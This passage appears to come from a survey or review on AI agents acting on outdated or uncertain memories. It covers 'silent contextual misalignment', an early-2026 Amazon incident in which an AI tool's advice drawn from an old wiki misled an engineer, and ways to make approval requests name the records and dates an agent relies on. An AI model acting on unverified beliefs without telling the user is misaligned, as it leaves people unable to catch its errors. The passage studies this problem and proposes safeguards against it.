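People can help catch an agent's false beliefs only if they can see which beliefs it is using. *Operative Contexts* distinguishes an agent's stored memory from its *operative context*, the information that guides its behavior. The paper uses the term "silent contextual misalignment" for cases where outdated, uncertain or misapplied information guides an action without the user's knowledge. It argues that agents should let users inspect and help repair the operative context, and should raise some conflicts before acting. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a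 benchmark in which agents must treat what they remember from earlier sessions as information they may need to recheck.

An incident at Amazon in early 2026 shows why a memory's source and age matter. Amazon said that one of several recent problems with its retail site involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company blamed user error and said the cause was unrelated to AI. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal document prepared for a meeting had first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a wider pattern of incidents, but that the reference was deleted before the meeting. If the tool had cited the wiki page and the date of its last edit, the engineer would have had a reason to check the advice.

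When an agent asks for approval, a general explanation may not be enough. When Peng and colleagues added the agent's reasons to its requests, the share of tasks handled correctly rose only from 36.0% to 40.7%. A more useful request would name the record the agent is relying on and its age: "I plan to wipe B because the inventory of 1 March lists no live data there. Nobody has checked since." To keep such messages short, the agent can use StateWise's first step to find the records that would change its plan if they were false, and list only those it hasn't just checked.

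Stating the assumption also helps when the user's request contains the outdated belief, as in the STALE questions that presuppose an old state. If someone with a broken leg asks for a bike maintenance plan, the agent can say that it is assuming they still ride every day. The user's reply may also show whether to revise or update, because "I never did" would mean the stored belief was always wrong, while "not since the accident" would mean it used to be true.
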